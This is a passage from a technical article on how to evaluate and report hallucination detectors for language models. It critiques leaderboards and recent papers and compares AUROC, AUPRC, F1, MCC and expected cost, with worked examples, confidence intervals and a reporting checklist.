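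With this many articles, random variation accounts for less than one point either way, but the detector's errors could matter much more. If its recall and false-positive rate were the same for every model, the ranking would still be right, although the gaps between models would look too small. The ranking can be wrong if these rates vary from model to model. Suppose two models both hallucinate in 5% of their summaries, and the detector catches 60% of these. Suppose it also wrongly flags 1% of the sound summaries from one model, which stays close to the article's wording, and 8% of those from the other, which paraphrases freely. Their published hallucination rates would then be 4.0% and 10.6%.

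Vectara's own researchers have tested an earlier version of the leaderboard, which used the open version of HHEM. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compares the leaderboard's ranking of ten models with a ranking based on human labels. The two rankings disagreed on the order of 16 of the 45 possible pairs of models, while a random ranking would disagree on about 22. The comparison is harsh, because the human labels cover only 75 articles, selected because detectors, including HHEM, often disagreed about summaries of them.

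Tamber and colleagues proposed a replacement called FaithJudge. Before an LLM judge assesses a summary, FaithJudge gives it other summaries of the same article in which people have marked the hallucinations. Its ranking disagreed with the human one on only six pairs. FaithJudge caught 322 of 396 summaries with clear hallucinations, a recall of 81.3%, and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 sound ones, a false-positive rate of 13.3%.

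A better ranking doesn't make the published rates accurate. With those error rates, a model that hallucinated in 5% of its summaries would appear to do so in 16.7%. Tamber and colleagues measured FaithJudge's false-positive rate on the hard articles, so it is probably lower on ordinary ones. Correcting a leaderboard properly would require people to label a sample of each model's summaries, including some that the detector passed.

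## How the results should be reported

Readers should be able to work out what a published score means for their own documents and tolerance of errors. Papers on hallucination detection often report too few figures for that, and different papers omit different ones.

### What recent papers publish

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) ranks 16 detectors by AUROC on 17 datasets, from trivia questions to computer code. An LLM labelled each answer by comparing it with reference answers, so "hallucinated" here mostly means wrong rather than ungrounded. AUROC suits such a broad comparison because the detectors' scores are on very different scales and it needs no threshold. But users have to pick a threshold, and AUROC doesn't give the precision or recall at any given threshold.

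SAPLMA, a classifier that uses a model's internal activity, had the highest AUROC in the main results, about 93%, on tasks where Llama 3.1 8B had to call software tools. If its scores for sound and hallucinated answers are normally distributed with equal variance, a threshold that gives 80% recall would wrongly flag about 10% of the sound answers. Precision would be about 89% if half the answers were hallucinated, but only 14% if 2% were. Li and colleagues excluded every response in which the model declined to answer, although a detector in use would have to classify those too.

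*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) uses F1 as the headline figure for TokenHD, a group of small detectors trained to highlight errors in mathematical reasoning. On 500 maths problems, the smallest TokenHD model had an F1 of 63.6%, compared with 55.1% for QwQ-32B, a model about 50 times its size. That F1 covers only the solutions that contain an error. On fully correct solutions, TokenHD wrongly flagged 5.2% of the tokens and QwQ-32B 0.2%. The paper reports both measures, but its claim that the small detector surpasses the large model is based on F1. The rate of wrong flags on correct solutions could matter more to a user whose model is usually right.

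A paper can name several measures and still report few of them. *HalluScan* lists six, including precision, recall and F1, but its table of the best and worst results leaves the F1 column blank, and the paper gives no detector's precision or recall. Its results are mostly AUROC scores, and one of the highest is fragile. A self-consistency method scored 93.2% on 200 answers to commonsense questions, but only five of those answers were hallucinated, so each of the five determines a fifth of the score.

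All five hallucinated answers also came from the same language model, while the 195 sound answers came from four models. Among that model's answers alone, the AUROC was 77.8%. Much of the 93.2% may therefore reflect general differences between the models' answers rather than differences between hallucinated and sound ones.

### AUROC and AUPRC when hallucinations are rare

In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) tried to find the exact token at which a hallucination begins. In their main test set, only 265 of 10,985 tokens (2.4%) were starting points. A simple neural network that processed each token separately had an AUROC of 90.0% but an AUPRC of only 33.0%.

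The two figures are consistent. At the paper's threshold, the network caught about 103 of the starting points and falsely flagged about 220 of the 10,720 other tokens. That is a false-positive rate of only about 2%, so the ROC curve looks good. But two thirds of the flags were wrong, which keeps the precision-recall curve low. An AUPRC of 33.0% is still far above the chance level of 2.4%.

Which detector performs better also depends on the measure. A larger network built on BERT, an older language model, had an AUROC of 89.5%, slightly lower than the simple network's, but a higher AUPRC, at 36.2%. When Gupta and Buscaldi gave the simple network data from randomly chosen layers of the language model instead of the layers they had selected as most informative, its AUPRC rose to 38.0% and its AUROC fell to 85.4%. Their selection therefore seems to have helped when judged by AUROC, but not by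 AUPRC.

Like many researchers, they prefer AUPRC for rare events, on the grounds that AUROC can be too optimistic. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute this. They found 424 publications that call AUPRC better for imbalanced data, 167 of which cite no source for the claim. Their own argument starts from two formulas. Set the threshold at the score of each hallucinated answer in turn, and average the results:

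AUROC = 1 − average of (false-positive rate)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − q) × average of (false-positive rate / share of answers flagged)

Here q is the prevalence, which is the same for every detector on a given test set. The only other difference is that AUPRC divides by the share of answers flagged. This share is smallest at the top of the ranking, so false alarms there lower AUPRC the most.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers are hallucinated. If a sound answer has the highest score and a hallucinated one has the second highest, swapping them raises AUPRC by 2.5 points. If a sound answer ranks 100th and a hallucinated one ranks 101st, with ten other hallucinated answers above them, swapping the two raises AUPRC by only about 0.005 points. Either swap raises AUROC by about 0.005 points.

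McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between AUPRC and AUROC should depend on the use rather than the class imbalance. They recommend AUPRC when false alarms are harmful and only the top of the ranking matters, and AUROC when misses are harmful or the use is unknown. They answer the complaint that AUROC looks misleadingly high by arguing that a score's level doesn't matter when comparing models, as long as the score rises with the right improvements.

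They also prove that AUPRC favours improvements in groups where positives are common, if scores are calibrated and the gap in prevalence between groups is very large. On real data the effect was mild. In hallucination detection, the groups could be types of task, so a developer who tuned for AUPRC on a mixed test set might mainly improve detection on the tasks where hallucinations are most common.

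Their argument about comparisons is sound, but many readers also want to know whether a detector performs well enough to use. A detector can have an AUROC of 90% even when two in three of its flags are wrong. AUROC is also not ideal for someone who needs high recall, because it gives equal weight to parts of the curve that this person will never use. Precision at a stated recall is more directly useful to both kinds of reader.

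### Delulu's paired design

*Delulu*, the benchmark of invented elements in computer code, has 1,951 pairs. Each pair contains a correct piece of code and a version with one invented element, such as a function that doesn't exist. Running the code confirmed that the first version works and the second fails. Each LLM judge assesses both versions separately, and the main score is the share of pairs in which it gets both right. A judge that flags everything would have 100% recall but would get no pair right.

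The paper also gives the formulas that link its rates to the four cells, so readers can recover the counts.

| Judge | Hallucinations caught (of 1,951) | False alarms (of 1,951) | Precision | Recall | F1 | MCC | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 1,830 | 35 | 98.1% | **93.8%** | **95.9%** | **0.921** | **92.1%** |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 1,779 | 60 | 96.7% | 91.2% | 93.9% | 0.882 | 88.2% |
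| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1,697 | 23 | **98.6%** | 87.0% | 92.5% | 0.864 | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,688 | 74 | 95.8% | 86.5% | 90.9% | 0.831 | 82.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1,631 | 115 | 93.4% | 83.6% | 88.2% | 0.781 | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1,656 | 207 | 88.9% | 84.9% | 86.9% | 0.744 | 74.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1,567 | 256 | 86.0% | 80.3% | 83.0% | 0.673 | 67.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1,397 | 408 | 77.4% | 71.6% | 74.4% | 0.508 | 52.3% |

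The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between a detector's verdicts and the labels:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

It is 1 when every verdict is right, 0 when the verdicts are unrelated to the labels, and −1 when every verdict is wrong.

The paper concludes that recall is the bottleneck for every judge, because recall varies about twice as much as precision. That ratio holds for the top five rows, where recall varies by 10.2 points and precision by 5.2. But across all eight judges the two ranges are almost equal, at 22.2 and 21.2 points, and the weaker judges have trouble with both.

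The pairs also show when a judge can't tell the two versions apart. GPT-4o mini gave both versions the same verdict in nearly half the pairs, accepting both in about 27% and rejecting both in about 19%. Its recall of 71.6% and precision of 77.4% don't show this.

Because half of the code is hallucinated by design, the precision figures won't carry over to real use. If only 2% of the code contained an invented element, the same error rates would give Claude 4.5 Opus a precision of about 52% and GPT-4o mini about 7%.

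The selection of test items matters too. Most of the pairs in *Delulu* were included because at least one of four judges had accepted the invented version. GPT-5.2-Codex was one of those judges and Claude 4.5 Opus wasn't, which may have put GPT-5.2-Codex at a disadvantage.

### The dispute over a single number

F1, balanced accuracy, the MCC and expected cost all reduce the four cells to one figure. F1's main advantage is that a detector can't score well on rare hallucinations by flagging almost nothing. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, objects that F1 rewards flagging for its own sake. This follows from writing F1 as

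1 − F1 = mistakes / (all hallucinations + all flags)

When two detectors make the same number of mistakes, the one that flags more has the higher F1. Three of Ferrer's examples show this effect. Each has 500 positive items, 500 negative items and 250 mistakes.

| Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 75% | 80.0% | 0.58 |
| 125 | 125 | 75% | 75.0% | 0.50 |
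| 250 | 0 | 75% | 66.7% | 0.58 |

*The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) recommends the MCC because accuracy and F1 can look far too good on imbalanced data, while the MCC is high only if the results are good in all four cells of the confusion matrix. Later papers extend the argument to balanced accuracy (*The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman, 2021) and AUROC (*The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*, Chicco and Jurman, 2023).

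Balanced accuracy can be high even when most of a detector's flags are wrong. *The MCC-F1 curve* (2020) has an example with a balanced accuracy of 0.83 and a precision of only 0.25. The lenient detector in the company example, with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate on traffic that is 2% hallucinated, is similar. Its balanced accuracy is 87.5%, compared with 74.5% for the strict detector, even though three quarters of its flags are wrong. The strict detector has the higher MCC, 0.49 compared with 0.43.

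Ferrer replies that the MCC has an odd bias of its own, because it equals recall plus specificity minus one, multiplied by a factor that grows as the detector's verdicts become more lopsided. In the table, the two detectors that make only one kind of mistake therefore score higher than the balanced one. The MCC also changes with prevalence. If half of the company's answers were hallucinated, the lenient detector would have the higher MCC, by 0.76 to 0.56.

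Ferrer recommends expected cost instead. If a miss is r times as bad as a false alarm, the average cost per answer is

cost = r × q × (1 − recall) + (1 − q) × false-positive rate

Dividing this cost by the cost of flagging everything or flagging nothing, whichever is lower, gives a normalized cost. A value above 1 means the detector is worse than that trivial rule. On the evenly split test of detectors A, B and C, the normalized costs are 0.40, 0.52 and 0.65 if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and 1.20, 2.52 and 0.85 if a miss is five times as bad. In the second case, detector A would be worse than flagging every answer, even though it has the best F1, accuracy and MCC.

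Choosing r is difficult because researchers can't know how much harm a miss does to each reader. Ferrer replies that the other measures also contain such choices. Accuracy gives the two errors equal weight, while balanced accuracy gives a miss 49 times the weight of a false alarm when 2% of answers are hallucinated, because there are 49 times as many sound answers as hallucinated ones.

Expected cost is the best measure for a company that knows its costs and the prevalence of hallucinations in its data. Because no single figure suits every reader of a benchmark, the results should include the four counts (true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives), from which readers can calculate any of these measures.

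### How much of a score is chance

A precision of 100% can rest on very little evidence. In one of Gupta and Buscaldi's tests on answers from a Mistral model, a detector had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.02. There were 57 starting points to find, so it must have flagged only one token, correctly. Another detector, with a recall of 0.05, flagged three.

When all n flags are correct, the lower end of the exact 95% confidence interval for precision is 0.025^(1/n). At that precision, all n flags would be correct 2.5% of the time.

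| Correct flags, with no false alarms | 95% interval for precision |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% to 100% |
| 3 | 29% to 100% |
| 81 | 95.5% to 100% |

The last row shows HHEM's result on RAGTruth++, which is solid evidence of high precision on that kind of material. Even with no false alarms, a detector needs at least 72 correct flags for the interval to exclude precision below 95%.

Small gaps between detectors also need care, because they can arise by chance. In the TRIVIA+ comparison by Chen and colleagues, the plain LLM judge had an F1 of 69.4% and the judge with three examples had 69.2%. They disagreed on about 45 answers, and the plain judge was right on about 26 of them. A fair coin tossed 45 times would give a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time.

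The margin of error for the gap in F1 is roughly two to three points, depending on how many of the disagreements were about hallucinated answers. That is about ten times the gap, so the test can't show which judge is better. Confirming such a small difference would take tens of thousands of answers.

Intervals can also be too narrow. *HalluScan* reports an interval of 88.3% to 97.6% for the AUROC based on five hallucinations. It used the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data, but every resample draws on the same five cases. In *Delulu*, the 1,951 pairs come from 950 distinct pieces of code, so many of the correct versions appear more than once. Claude 4.6 Sonnet's lead on precision comes from 23 false alarms against 35, some of which may be repeats, and could easily be due to chance.

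### Thresholds chosen on the test answers

Choosing a threshold on the test answers inflates the score through the winner's curse that Lipton and colleagues describe. Suppose ten thresholds all have a true F1 of 70%, and chance moves each measured score by about two points. If the errors were independent, the best of the ten would score about 73% on average. Neighbouring thresholds give the same verdict on most answers, so the inflation is usually smaller. It grows when the test set is small or the developer tries more settings.

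Ferrer points out that if researchers could adjust a detector's scores freely using the test labels, they could map every score to the right answer and get a perfect result, but the adjustment would be useless on new data. Li and colleagues split each dataset into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, which leaves answers outside the test set for choosing a threshold.

*HalluScan* reversed the scores of three of its six methods before comparing them, because those methods tended to give higher hallucination scores to correct answers. If a score is pure noise, its AUROC will be below 50% about half the time, and reversing it after seeing the labels will make it look better than chance. The reversal should therefore be tested on new answers.

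A threshold tuned on separate answers can still fail if the prevalence of hallucinations changes. *HalluScan* tuned thresholds for F1 on science questions, where 93% of answers were hallucinated. On commonsense questions, where 2.5% of answers were hallucinated, those thresholds had an average F1 of only 6%. Even on the science questions their average F1 was 85%, while flagging every answer, one of the baselines the study lists, would have scored 96%.

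### Vendors' tests of their own detectors

*Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (Sardana, 2025) compared five detectors on six datasets, counting any incorrect answer as a hallucination. The Trustworthy Language Model (TLM), a product of the company Cleanlab, came first or joint first on all six. The paper gives the author's affiliation as San Jose State University, but the code is in Cleanlab's repository, so the study can reasonably be read as a vendor's test.

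Sardana credits TLM with "the highest precision and recall" on several datasets but publishes only ROC curves and AUROC. Readers can't work out precision from those without the prevalence, which the paper doesn't report.

The study also involved choices that could affect the ranking. Four of the six datasets came from one collection, and Sardana left out some others from that collection after finding many labelling errors in them. Lynx had been trained on those four, so its results cover only the other two. Both choices are defensible, but vendors have an interest in the outcome, as Quotient AI and Blue Guardrails did in the earlier comparisons. The raw counts would let readers see how much the results depend on such choices. The most useful thing a vendor could release is the label and score for every test answer, including those in the excluded datasets.

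### A reporting list

A report on a hallucination detector should:

- give the counts in all four cells at the recommended threshold
- name the positive class, and define "hallucinated" as either unsupported by the source or factually false
- state whether it counts answers, claims, spans or tokens
- give the prevalence in the test set and, if known, in real use
- explain how the developer chose the threshold, and on which data
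- include the scores for flagging everything and for flagging nothing
- give precision at stated levels of recall, such as 80%, 90% and 95%
- attach an interval to each score, and count disagreements when two detectors are close
- show the results for each dataset separately

The last item matters because averages can hide large differences. In *OpenHalDet*, a detector called MIND had an average AUROC of 75.5% on answers from Llama 3.2 3B, but 88.0% on tool-use tasks and 59.4% on summaries.

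### Detectors A, B and C in this form

The test set is a single dataset of 1,000 whole answers, 500 of them hallucinated, and "hallucinated" is the positive class. Suppose each developer fixed the threshold before the test. The brackets give 95% intervals.

| | A | B | C | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 400 | 250 | 475 | 500 |
| False positives | 100 | 10 | 300 | 500 |
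| False negatives | 100 | 250 | 25 | 0 |
| True negatives | 400 | 490 | 200 | 0 |
| Precision | 80% (76–83%) | **96%** (93–98%) | 61% (58–65%) | 50% |
| Recall | 80% (76–83%) | 50% (46–54%) | 95% (93–97%) | **100%** |
| F1 | **80.0%** | 65.8% | 74.5% | 66.7% |
| Precision if 10% of answers are hallucinated | 31% | **74%** | 15% | 10% |

Flagging nothing would have no recall and an accuracy of 50%.

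B is the better choice for a reader who needs precision, for example because the software blocks flagged answers automatically, but it misses half of the hallucinations. The intervals for precision don't overlap, so B is reliably more precise on this kind of material. C is the better choice for a reader who needs recall, if someone can check its flags. If 10% of answers were hallucinated, C would flag about 64% of all answers, so reviewers could skip only about a third.

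The counts also show that, at 10% prevalence, A has the lowest expected harm when a miss is between about 5.4 and 24 times as bad as a false alarm. B is best below that range, and C is best above it until a miss is 72 times as bad, beyond which flagging everything is best. If a miss is less than about a third as bad as a false alarm, flagging nothing is best.

All of this assumes fixed thresholds. If the developers also released their scores, the report could include precision at stated levels of recall. The figures below assume that the scores are normally distributed with equal spread.

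| Detector | Precision at 50% recall | Precision at 80% recall | Precision at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91.5% | 80.0% | 66.2% |
| B | **96.2%** | **87.6%** | **73.6%** |
| C | 85.9% | 73.3% | 61.3% |

In that case, both readers should choose B and set different thresholds.
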